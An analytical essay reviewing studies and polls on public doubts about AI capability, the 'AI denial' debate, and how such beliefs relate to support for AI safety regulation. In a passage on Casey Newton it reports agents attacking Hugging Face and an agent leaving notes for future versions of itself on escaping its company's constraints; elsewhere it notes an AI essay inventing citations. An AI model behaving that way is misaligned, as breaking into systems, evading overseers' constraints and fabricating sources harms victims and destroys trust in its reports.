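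The reasoning fails if the tasks that are hard for people aren't the ones that are hard for the machine. Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% of them right, compared with 67% for people, but it did no better on the problems that people found easy. Participants still expected it to do better on those. They lowered their opinion of it more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and raised their opinion more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one.

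Dreyfuss and Raux then showed about 900 parents and expectant parents real failures by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were equally useless, but some were sillier than others. They give the example of a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy. Answers about where to install the seat or the best brand of baby food would both be useless, but only the second would make the chatbot look stupid.

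Parents' trust in the chatbot, Dewey, fell by 75% more after silly answers than after reasonable ones. When offered a link to the chatbot or to some articles, 39% of those who had seen silly answers chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) went on to use it, so the difference in use is unreliable. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful.

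A newer experiment did not find the same effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 Americans watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. Some participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and others on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded.

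They bid an average of 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The two experiments may not conflict, because a botched three-box diagram is a much less ridiculous mistake than baby food in place of a car seat. Anthis and colleagues also showed people a summary of the tool's record, which may have made its weaknesses easy to learn.

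The number of errors did matter, though less than it should have. If a tool works nine times in ten, a chance at 50 cents is worth about 45 cents, and if it works half the time, about 25. The average bid fell only from 27 cents to 21. (Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which may explain why even the highest bids were low.)

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) also reports that people change their minds about AI too little. Its 240 participants carried their impression of an AI system from one task to the next, even when the tasks were unrelated. Someone who gets a bad answer about a recipe may therefore expect bad answers about taxes, and a few good answers won't quickly change her mind.

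People can generalize from a good first impression in the same way. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found in experiments that people tended to overestimate AI's performance relative to their own, and expected its abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't. So these habits of judgement explain equally well why some people write AI off after one blunder and why others trust it too much.

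### Progress that outsiders can't see

Some people may have missed the advance because they thought computers could already do these things. Programmers used to learn early that a computer could multiply huge numbers instantly but could barely tell a cat from a dog in a photograph. Search engines and voice assistants hid this weakness from everyone else. Someone who had typed loosely worded questions into Google for twenty years, and usually found what she wanted, might reasonably see ChatGPT as a slightly better Google.

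This explanation is consistent with the fact that a large share of Americans think chatbots look up their answers, but it is based on anecdotes. Surveys from before 2022 on what people thought computers could do would be better evidence, if any exist.

The greatest recent gains have been in mathematics and programming, where outsiders can't easily judge them. Most people can't tell an important proof from a trivial one, and may not find it remarkable that a computer is good at mathematics. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants were impressed when ChatGPT solved hard problems, but they could see the problems for themselves. Someone who only reads that an AI system has settled a conjecture by Erdős can't judge the difficulty in the same way, while anyone can recognize the failure in a video of a chatbot getting a simple question wrong.

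### Tests that stop counting

People also stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the rule that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

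People had good reason to stop using chess as a test after Deep Blue showed that a machine could win at it without any other ability. It is harder to defend someone who drops every test as soon as a machine passes it and never says what result would change their mind.

The psychologists Santoro and Monin studied a related habit in experiments published in 2023. They used a list of 20 human attributes, some of which people think AI largely shares, such as using logic, and others that people think of as distinctively human, such as having a personality. In the main experiment, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees. Those who read about AI rated personality, morality and relationships as more essential to being human than the other group did.

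This is good evidence that people redefine humanity when machines advance. It is little evidence that they underrate the machines, because someone can decide that morality matters more to being human than logic does and still accept that AI is good at logic. Santoro and Monin wonder whether people will eventually get used to the advances and stop changing their definition.

### Whether dislike becomes doubt

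People who dislike AI have a motive to believe that it doesn't work. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when a wish affects how someone weighs evidence. Most of the relevant experiments on AI are about art.

*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments with 2,965 people, who thought less of art labeled as AI-made even when they said they couldn't distinguish it from human work. *Defending humankind* reports four more experiments, with 1,708 people, in which participants found the same artwork less creative and less awe-inspiring when they believed AI had made it. The effect was stronger among those who thought only humans can be creative, as one would expect if they were protecting that belief.

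Art may be a special case, however. *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* points out that motives can influence judgement more when a work is open to many interpretations, because nobody can prove the judge wrong. A person may also value a painting for the effort and experience behind it, in which case the label is relevant. Neither point applies to judging whether a computer program runs.

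*A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (Cun, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same bias in judgements of logic. Participants rated the reasoning in two unlabelled essays on the same topic, one by a person and one by AI. At least nine in ten participants correctly guessed which was which. The AI essay got the lower average score, and Cun and colleagues conclude that people's existing opinion of AI's reasoning significantly influenced their ratings.

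The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Participants rated the essays and gave their opinions of AI writing in the same study, so some may have had a low opinion of it because they had just read a poor example. The study used only one pair of essays, and the human one may simply have been better. The bias also seems to go in both directions, since some participants praised the AI essay for citing research when the AI had invented the citations.

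None of these experiments tested whether disliking AI makes people doubt what it can do, which is the most important step. A direct test would give randomly chosen participants a reason to dislike AI that has nothing to do with its abilities, such as an article about data centres and electricity bills. All participants would then predict how well a system does on a series of tasks, and be paid for accuracy. If those given the reason predicted worse performance than the others, dislike would be a cause of doubt.

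Polls suggest that disliking AI and doubting its capabilities don't always go together. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* reports that the share of Americans with a negative view of AI rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years, yet over 70% think it is advancing too quickly.

### Claims that sound like advertising

Companies that sell AI also publish most of the news about what it can do, so people have good reason to be wary. For example, an OpenAI executive mistakenly claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems.

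The suspicion extends to warnings about AI's dangers. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, accuses big AI companies of calling AI dangerous to block free, open-source competitors. Others think the warnings are just a way to advertise the product. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* calls this a comforting story that spares people from believing the warnings, and replies that many of the scientists who give them have nothing to gain. PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems, and its account of people's psychology is mostly argument, with little data on AI.

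The advertising theory also doesn't easily explain a warning that came before OpenAI. In February 2015, ten months before he and others announced the company, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But he could have been sincere then and still have found the warnings useful later.

No one knows how many people doubt AI's capabilities for this reason. The examples come mainly from social media, where the angriest replies are often the easiest to find.

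### Who calls it denial

Some writers treat all this doubt as denial. In late 2025 Louis Rosenberg, who runs the company Unanimous AI, wrote in VentureBeat that society had fallen into "a collective state of AI denial". He thinks people can't face the prospect of machines cleverer than they are, so they tell themselves that progress has stalled and AI is a bubble. He calls this the first stage of grief.

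Rosenberg offers this as a personal belief and cites no research on what people feel. The stages of grief come from a 1969 book by the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross about dying patients, and later studies have given little support to the idea that people go through them in order. A sceptic could just as easily use the same kind of explanation against him, by saying that investors believe in AI because they can't bear to have wasted their money.

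He was right that models were still improving. But he also argues from surveys in which 85% of organisations had increased their spending on AI and 20% were getting tangible value from it. Increased spending shows what companies hope AI will do, and a sceptic could cite the other 80% of organisations.

Mounk's *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* describes three forms of denialism in the press: that AI is incompetent, that it is a stochastic parrot, and that its economic impact will be small. These claims are not equally well supported. Measurements contradict the first if it means that AI can't do difficult work, although Mounk concedes that chatbots still invent quotations. The second combines the mistaken idea that AI only copies text with the open question of whether it understands. The third is a forecast, and the modest rise in software releases so far gives it some support.

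The journalist Casey Newton used the word in July 2026, in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face, and Reuters had reported that an agent at OpenAI left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's constraints. When Newton posted about the notes on Bluesky, many people dismissed the story. Some called it a marketing stunt. Others said software has no intentions, or that the model was only imitating hacker stories in its training data.

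Only the first of these responses denies that something happened. It is a very weak explanation of the attack, because Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible. Doubts about the notes were more reasonable, since Reuters relied on unnamed sources. The claim that software has no intentions is a philosophical position, and Newton describes the point about training data more as "beside the point" than as wrong. He mainly objects that all three responses give people an excuse to stop thinking about the danger, which people can do without getting any facts wrong.

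Newton compares dismissing claims about AI as marketing with accusing climate scientists of being in it for the money. Some people who worry about AI's dangers fear that the resemblance will grow, and that people who hate AI will come to reject plain evidence of what it can do. The comparison has a serious weakness, which is that the richest companies in the climate debate had an interest in denying the evidence, while the richest AI companies have an interest in people believing it. Climate scientists also publish data that others can check, while AI companies keep much of theirs secret.

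### Rejecting the project

Emily Bender answered Rosenberg in January 2026 in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*. She says the denial label portrays critics as frightened, ill-informed or prone to wishful thinking so that others can dismiss them. She says they are in fact rejecting certain premises, including that AI is a single thing, that it is inevitable, and that it will bring unlimited productivity. In her account, they would rather talk about the workers, artists and communities that the industry harms.

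Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, wants critics to test AI on the hardest tasks before they give up on it. Bender declines because she doesn't consider it her job to help companies prove how useful their products are.

Bender's main point is sound. A person can know exactly what AI can do and still oppose it, just as someone can oppose nuclear power without doubting that reactors produce electricity. But she has also made factual claims about what these systems can do, such as that their correct answers are due to chance. Those claims need testing like anyone else's. A critic who won't run the tests can rely on other people's results, but then she has to accept the results that contradict her claims too.

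Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, by the lawyer Richard Stevens, objects to the label "denialist". Denialism means rejecting established facts despite overwhelming evidence, while denial can be an ordinary reaction to unpleasant news. Stevens accuses Rosenberg of shifting from one to the other and of attacking pundits he never names. He says this poisons the well by teaching readers to distrust the critics before hearing their arguments.

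Stevens is right about this, and his definition suggests when the word "denial" would be fair. He accepts that it would apply to someone who said that AI systems never improve. "Capability denial" could sensibly mean rejecting a demonstrated capability despite knowing the evidence for it. Most of the public would not qualify, because they have never seen the evidence.

### Sorting what people say about AI

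Morris (2026), in *VET*, proposes a more careful way to compare opinions. Meredith Ringel Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, sorts statements about AI by valence (whether AI is good or bad), effectiveness (how well it works) and trajectory (how fast it is improving, spreading and changing society). She uses these to describe four common narratives in the American media:

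| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | One of Morris's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast | Sam Altman |
| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast | Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow | Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, authors of *The AI Con* |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, authors of "AI as Normal Technology" |

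The three dimensions are more useful than the four names. For example, Rosenberg describes AI in his article as very effective and improving fast, but he also fears it will manipulate people and says it is getting too smart too fast. That makes him closest to Doom, although Bender calls him a booster.

Gary Marcus's remark that "now it seems like we are stuck" is only about AI's progress, not about whether AI is good or bad. Morris places him under Denial mainly because he also claims that the methods behind today's systems will never succeed. Her category therefore includes both an error and a position on an open question.

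Helen Toner's remark that AI may keep getting better and also "keep sucking in important ways" fits none of the four. It fairly describes much of the evidence, which shows both continued progress and patchy effectiveness.

Views about valence depend on values, so evidence about capability can't refute them. Only claims about effectiveness and trajectory can amount to denial in the sense of rejecting demonstrated facts. Morris sees a conflict between deniers' claim that AI is ineffective and their warning that people will adopt it too quickly. But both can be true, because when an employer uses bad software to reject job applicants, the harm comes from the software working badly.

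Her case against Denial is strong where she cites new mathematics and AI's discovery of security flaws that human experts had missed. It is weaker where she cites a score of 87.6% on SWE-bench, because OpenAI had already rejected the main version of that benchmark. She also relies on executives' statements about how much of their companies' code AI writes.

### Who benefits from each story

AI companies gain customers and investment when people believe their products are powerful. They may also gain from doubt, since lawmakers are less likely to restrict a technology they think is weak. Rosenberg sells AI, and Newton, who agrees with the safety concerns of companies such as Anthropic, discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

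People who dismiss AI have interests too. Bender's reply ends with an advertisement for *The AI Con*, and Marcus has built much of his public reputation on predicting that language models will disappoint. Stevens is a fellow of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, and his centre asks for donations to support its work on "human exceptionalism", a cause that would be harder to defend if machines seemed to think. These critics have far less money at stake than the companies do, but people can be as reluctant to lose a reputation as to lose money.

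Journalists and social media platforms benefit from strong opinions of either kind. Morris suggests the Normalcy narrative gets less attention than the other three because media tend to amplify whatever is extreme or negative.

This affects how much weight a claim deserves when nobody else can check it, though it doesn't show who is right. Anyone can check a formal proof by running it through Lean, so they don't have to trust the company that produced it. But outsiders mostly have to take a company's word for how much of its own research AI now leads, and people who withhold judgement until someone independent has examined the records are not in denial.

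## How beliefs about capability affect support for safety policy

Someone who thinks AI can't do much might either oppose or support regulating it. She might decide that AI is too weak to be dangerous, so safety policy has nothing to prevent. Writers who complain of capability denial mostly fear this conclusion. Or she might want the government to stop companies from trusting unreliable software with hiring, policing and medical advice, a position closer to Emily Bender's objections.

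The two hypotheses predict different gaps between doubters and everyone else, depending on the policy.

| Policy | If doubters see no danger | If doubters fear unreliable software |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the most advanced models before release | Doubters support it less | No clear difference |
| A slower pace of development | Doubters support it less | No clear difference |
| Audits of software that screens job applicants | Little difference | Doubters support it more |
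| Liability for chatbots that give false medical advice | Little difference | Doubters support it more |

Both hypotheses could be true, of different people or of the same person. Someone might want audits of hiring software but see no point in reviewing OpenAI's latest model. If that person tells a pollster they want "more regulation", nobody can tell which kind they mean.

People who think AI is very capable may also want less regulation, because they expect AI to bring more benefits. So convincing a doubter that AI is capable could raise or lower their support for regulation.

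### The majorities of 2026

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October, found that 66% wanted more and 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation was six points higher than in December 2025 and included majorities of both parties. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found in February and March that 65% of 1,330 adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. According to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74% of voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

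Both kinds of doubter could have answered these questions, so the answers don't show which hypothesis is right. A June poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, is more useful. The institute asked 1,007 likely voters about a formal government review of the most advanced models before their wide release. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that 68% were in favour, as were 64% of Republicans. People who see no danger in AI should like this policy least, so they are unlikely to make up more than the remaining 32%. Some of that 32% will have had other reasons or no opinion.

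In an Associated Press-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). At least roughly six in ten must therefore have rated both that important. But "human control" is vague, and could mean anything from keeping control of a system more intelligent than any person to having a nurse check the dose that a chatbot recommends.

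Support is also high among people who don't know how AI works. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They asked how language models work and rewarded correct answers. In the comparison group of 3,304 people, only 24% chose the correct answer, prediction, over a fixed set of rules or a copy of how the brain works, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. In the same group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, so at least 40% of the group both wanted intervention and got the question wrong.

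Not knowing how AI works doesn't stop people from wanting rules for it. Beliefs about capability may still affect their support, because someone who thinks a chatbot copies the human brain may overrate what it can do and want rules for that reason.

### Why some people reject warnings of extinction

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American research and advocacy organisation, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed, and why. In the sample that gave reasons, 31.2% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts their explanations into themes and reports each theme as a share of those who disagreed.

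| Reason | Share of those who disagreed | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | 7% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | 7% |
| People will stay in control | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| The danger is science fiction | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | 0.2% |

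(One person could give several reasons, so the shares overlap.)

Outright doubt about AI's capability appears to have been a rare reason for rejecting the statement. About 17 people (5%) called AI incapable, and many of them meant that it lacks consciousness or emotions. Only two people argued that AI can't hurt anyone without a body.

The themes probably understate how much doubt about AI's capability mattered, though. Some people whose answers were grouped under "not yet" described weak technology. One said "it's just taking information and rewriting it", and another couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take down text messages reliably. Some of those who expected people to stay in control thought that a program can only do what someone programmed it to do. If every answer under "not yet", "control" and "not capable" rested on doubt about capability, that would be up to 11% of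 the whole sample. A few people who simply asserted that AI won't cause extinction may have had the same doubt without mentioning it.

People who disagreed with the statement also didn't necessarily oppose safety policy. Many respondents objected to the comparison with nuclear war, and some added that AI needed careful monitoring anyway. Rethink Priorities was struck by how many people seemed to think that if AI couldn't cause extinction now, nobody needed to worry about it now. That reasoning ignores how long it takes to pass a law or learn how to make a system safe, but people can reason this way even if they are right about what AI could do in 2023.

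These answers predate the break-in at Hugging Face, and a newer survey could repeat the question to see whether fewer people now say "not yet". The polls of 2026 more often measure how much people fear AI than why they fear it. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that in October 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% a high risk of human extinction. So a large majority believes AI has at least one dangerous capability, although some of the 73% may have been thinking of human criminals who use it.

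### Who wants regulation when there is a trade-off

People can easily agree that AI needs rules when the rules involve no trade-offs. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, which makes people choose between alternatives.

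Each participant saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and picked one from each pair. Three pairs were about AI in the workplace, three about AI in policing and three about AI in war. Software randomly gave each proposal an aim (protecting people from harm or promoting innovation), a type of author (governments or technology firms) and a scope (national or international).

Because the software chose at random, the proposals aimed at safety were, on average, otherwise the same as those aimed at innovation. If people picked the safety proposals more often, the aim must be the reason. People picked about 56% of the safety proposals they saw and 44% of the innovation proposals, a difference of 12 percentage points.

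Those figures understate the preference, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same aim, so one of them had to win whatever people thought of it. If *p* is how often the safety proposal won when the aims differed, then

0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × *p* = 0.56

and *p* is about 0.6. Six to four is a clear preference, but a good deal weaker than the eight in ten Americans who told AP-NORC that human control was very important. Many people want safety and also want innovation. The preference was weakest in India and China, and in China it could have been chance.

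Lundgren and Tallberg also asked how strongly people agreed that AI requires regulation. Those who saw AI more as a risk than an opportunity agreed more strongly, and so did those who knew more about AI. Left-right political views made no difference, and trust in technology firms made no significant difference. The result for trust is surprising because *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports that distrust of big technology companies runs across party lines in the United States.

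Neither measure captures what people think AI can do. The knowledge test had three factual questions, with the answers "face recognition", "Anthropic" and "deepfakes" (realistic fake images and recordings). Someone could answer all three correctly and still believe that AI has stopped improving. People may see AI as a risk because they think it is powerful or because they think it is unreliable, so the finding about risk fits both hypotheses equally well. Both findings are also correlations, and interest in the subject could make people both better informed and more supportive of rules.

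Other studies disagree about whether knowledge matters. Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans in which people who said they knew more about AI were no more or less worried about it. Knowledge, politics, age, sex and several other characteristics together explained only 8% of the variation in worry. This may not contradict Lundgren and Tallberg, who tested people's knowledge instead of asking them to rate it and measured support for regulation instead of worry.

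*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a German survey of 1,506 people from June 2023 using a Bayesian network, a statistical model that shows which answers help to predict which others. Support for legal requirements depended mainly on people's politics and on whether they thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. The second link explains little, because people who think the planned rules are too weak want rules almost by definition.

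Support for safety policy seems to depend more on how people expect AI to affect the country than on what they know about it. In the Annenberg survey, 83% of those who expected a very negative impact said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive one. Only about 90 people were in the second group, so the 43% could easily be off by ten points. These answers also don't show how capable people think AI is, since a bad impact can come from either powerful systems or poor ones. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a study of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, similarly argues that AI's place in party politics will depend on who people think will win and lose from it.

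### Telling people that powerful AI is near

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how people respond to hearing that very capable AI is coming soon. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, while the fourth got no date.

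According to the abstract reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), an earlier date generally didn't make people more worried about losing jobs. Nor did it raise support for a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), limits on automation, or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a date, they found more concern about unemployment than in the fourth group, but no change in the policies people wanted. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the extra concern as modest and adds that only the 2060 text raised worry significantly on its own, perhaps because people found that date more believable.

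The experiment is evidence against the idea that forecasts of shorter timelines automatically produce demands for action, but it is weak evidence about safety policy because all three policies concerned jobs. A person could think retraining is a waste of money and still want the government to review advanced models before release. The texts also barely changed people's estimates of when jobs would disappear, so the experiment mainly shows that one short text rarely shifts that belief. People whose estimates did change might have changed their policy views too.

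The experiment could also have missed a small effect. If the groups were equal in size and the answers had been yes or no, comparing the 1,830 people who read a date with the other 610 would usually fail to detect a difference smaller than about six or seven percentage points.

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, summarise earlier experiments by Zhang in which information about automation changed people's beliefs about its risks but not their policy preferences. In another experiment they describe, by Gallego and colleagues, information about the risks of technology raised support for slowing technological change, though not for compensating people who lose out. Slowing technological change is much closer to safety policy than basic income is, so the lack of any effect on support for basic income and retraining may not carry over to rules about AI itself.

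Showing people a capability may also work better than telling them about it. Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of language models doing the most frequent core task in their own occupation. Battiston and colleagues report that this affected support for AI regulation and for a tax on automation, presumably by raising it, but did not affect support for ordinary redistribution. Of these experiments, this one best supports the hypothesis that people who doubt AI's capabilities want fewer limits on it because they see no threat. But the videos showed a threat to the participants' own jobs, and nobody knows whether a video of an AI doing something unrelated to the viewer's work, such as proving a theorem, would have the same effect.

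Researchers have also started to test corrections. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, a conference paper from April 2026, describes an experiment that corrects people's beliefs about how likely AI is to automate their own job, and measures the effect on their anxiety and the policies they support. Because this experiment only corrects beliefs about jobs, researchers still need separate experiments on the beliefs that AI only copies text or that it stopped improving in 2025.

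### Letting people try it

Direct experience of AI can reduce support for limiting it. In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues asked 1,041 working-age British adults to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge which of two texts was more persuasive, and answer questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged a randomly chosen half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

Those who used it were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that AI benefits them or does more good than harm. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses. They didn't become more afraid for their own jobs, but their support for government training programmes rose, perhaps because they thought other people would need the help.

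The great majority of those who used ChatGPT rated it useful, so many of them had probably just seen that it could do more than they thought. If believing in AI's capabilities always increased support for limits, the result should have been the opposite. People may learn about danger and usefulness separately. Someone who sees ChatGPT improve an email learns that it is capable but not that it could be dangerous, while someone who watched an agent break into a company's network would learn both.

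All the participants had ChatGPT accounts, though 23% said they never used them. The chatbots of July 2023 were also far weaker than those of 2026. Participants gave their opinions right after ChatGPT had helped them with a tedious task, when they might think well of it. Wider use since then hasn't made the public content with existing rules. Navigator Research found that even AI's heaviest users want more regulation.

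Battiston and colleagues varied whether AI's power sounded good or bad. They randomly assigned people to read an invented politician's statement about automation and AI, or no statement. The politician promised higher productivity and new jobs in the optimistic version, warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions in the pessimistic version, and did both in a third.

The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted political intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the mixed one raised it by 4 points. The optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6 points, even though all three described a technology powerful enough to transform the economy. Persuading people that AI is powerful may therefore do little to increase support for safety policy unless they also believe it could hurt people.

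### What campaigners have tried

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot experiment in which 100 Americans each read one of four short texts explaining the danger of AI. One listed experts' warnings, another explained how AI can pursue its goals too literally, a third used an analogy to describe superhuman AI, and the fourth told a story in which people gradually lose control. After reading for about three minutes, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

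Wilson concludes that brief explanations clearly change people's minds, but his experiment is too weak to show this. Nobody read an unrelated text for comparison. He didn't measure anyone's opinions beforehand and instead asked people how the text had affected them, so they could easily guess the answer he hoped for. Twenty of the hundred participants were his friends and family. The differences between the four texts' effects could also have been due to chance, so the results can't show whether the ideas in the texts mattered. They also don't show whether anyone came to believe that AI was more capable, as opposed to less controllable.

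In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about extinction were the least effective at mobilising people in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children worked best. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They are also campaigners, and wrote the paper to advise others on raising public demand for AI rules.

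If they are right, doubts about AI's most advanced capabilities may matter less than they seem to. A parent who reads about a teenager who died by suicide after talking with a chatbot can demand rules, whatever she thinks about superhuman AI. But the rules she wants may not limit advanced AI, since an age check on companion chatbots, for example, would do nothing about an agent that escapes its test environment.

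### How much better information could change

Since support is already high, correcting doubts about capability can't raise it much. Suppose that a fifth of Americans doubt that AI can do much, and that half of these doubters want more regulation. For the total to be 66%, 70% of everyone else must want it:

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 70% = 66%

If better information raised doubters' support to the level of everyone else's, total support would rise from 66% to 70%. If there were twice as many doubters, and their support was again 20 points lower than everyone else's, total support would rise by 8 points. These numbers are illustrative, because no poll has measured support separately among people who doubt AI's capabilities. If the other hypothesis is right, and doubters want rules more than other people do, better information would lower total support.

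Effects this small are hard to detect in a random sample of the public. Researchers would need about 2,200 people in each group to reliably detect a rise in support from 66% to 70%. If they recruited only doubters, and a demonstration raised support among them from 50% to 70%, about 100 in each group would be enough. No demonstration will persuade everyone, so a sensible study would recruit several hundred people.

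The study should also separate the effect of seeing that AI is capable from the effect of seeing that it is dangerous. One group of people who doubt AI's abilities could watch a system do something impressive but harmless, such as proving a theorem. A second group could watch one break into a test network, and a third could watch something unrelated. All three would then say what they think AI can do and which of the policies in the first table they support. If only the break-in raised support for reviewing advanced models, fear would be the cause, and a campaign that only convinced people that AI is capable would not raise that support.

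### Priorities, votes and signatures

People can support AI regulation without considering it a priority. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from about May 2026, says AI was still not among Americans' 20 most important issues, although in January it was rising in importance faster than any other issue. By October, Navigator Research found that more Americans wanted the president and Congress to make AI a priority, but they still put inflation and the economy first.

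Doubts about what AI can do may affect how high a priority people give safety policy more than whether they support it. People can easily support a rule for a technology they think is weak, but few would choose a candidate because of that rule. The Rethink Priorities answers fit this, since the most common objection was that other problems mattered more, and the "not yet" answers were also about urgency. But people who think AI is powerful also rank the cost of living above it, so doubt can't be the only reason AI is a low priority.

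Most people who say they will act don't. Battiston and colleagues gave participants a choice of three real Change.org petitions. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, and about 3% did. Some who didn't sign may have disliked following a link to another site at the end of a survey. Opinion and willingness to act could also move in opposite directions. The mixed statement about AI made people more likely to want intervention, but statements that weren't purely pessimistic reduced willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points.

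Anyone who wanted to vote based on AI policy would have had trouble choosing a party. AP-NORC found that few Americans thought either major party was better at handling AI, though 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of it. In the Annenberg survey, 24% thought Kamala Harris, his opponent in 2024, would have done about the same as he had on AI regulation, a larger share than for any other issue.

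In June 2026, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers, in the city. The Star-Telegram lists the usual complaints about data centres as energy and water use, electronic waste and noise. People can object to all of these whatever they believe AI can do.
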